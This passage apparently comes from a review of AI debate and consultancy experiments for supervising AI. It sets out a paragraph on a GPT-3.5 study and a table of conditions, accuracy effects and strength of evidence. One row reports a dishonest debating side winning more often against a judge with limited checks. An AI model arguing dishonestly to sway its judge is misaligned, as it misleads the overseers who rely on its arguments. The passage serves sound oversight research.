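The main experiment had no opponent. In a smaller preliminary experiment, participants chatted with GPT-3.5 about similar questions. They were right 69% of the time, or 73% if they had first read arguments for both answers, while GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time. Recchia and colleagues did not test debates with several rounds, in which an opponent might have supplied the contradiction that participants couldn't find.

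### Conditions and evidence compared

| What varied | Effect on accuracy | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's reasoning and answer length (Kenton and colleagues) | Restricting them made verdicts worse; a critic and a rebuttal restored most of the proposer's accuracy | Moderate; real training, but effort and ability changed together |
| Number of votes by the same judge (Khan and colleagues) | About 4 points higher in debate, slightly lower in consultancy | Moderate; one judge model and one kind of question |
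| Critic's advantage over the judge (Elasky and colleagues) | Debate helped in three of five pairings, where the critic was better and the judge checked its claims | Suggestive; few pairings and no training |
| Rewarding the critic for correct verdicts (Kenton and colleagues) | Verdicts improved only slowly | Weak; the cause is unknown |
| Debate or consultancy, with marked quotations (Khan and colleagues) | People were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% unaided | Strong for hidden stories; untested elsewhere |
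| Human or AI speakers (*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*) | Debate beat consultancy by 10 points with human speakers, but not with GPT-4 | Moderate; the groups were not fully comparable |
| A few checks chosen by the judge (fictional countries) | The dishonest side won more often | Weak; one artificial experiment with an unreliable checker |
| Views on COVID-19 (Rahman and colleagues) | Both groups gained about 7 points from debate | Fairly strong for the overall gain, weak for differences between groups |
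| Research suggestions after reading the AI's answer (Recchia and colleagues) | No gain; people did no better than the AI alone | Strong for these suggestions, but no test of full debate |
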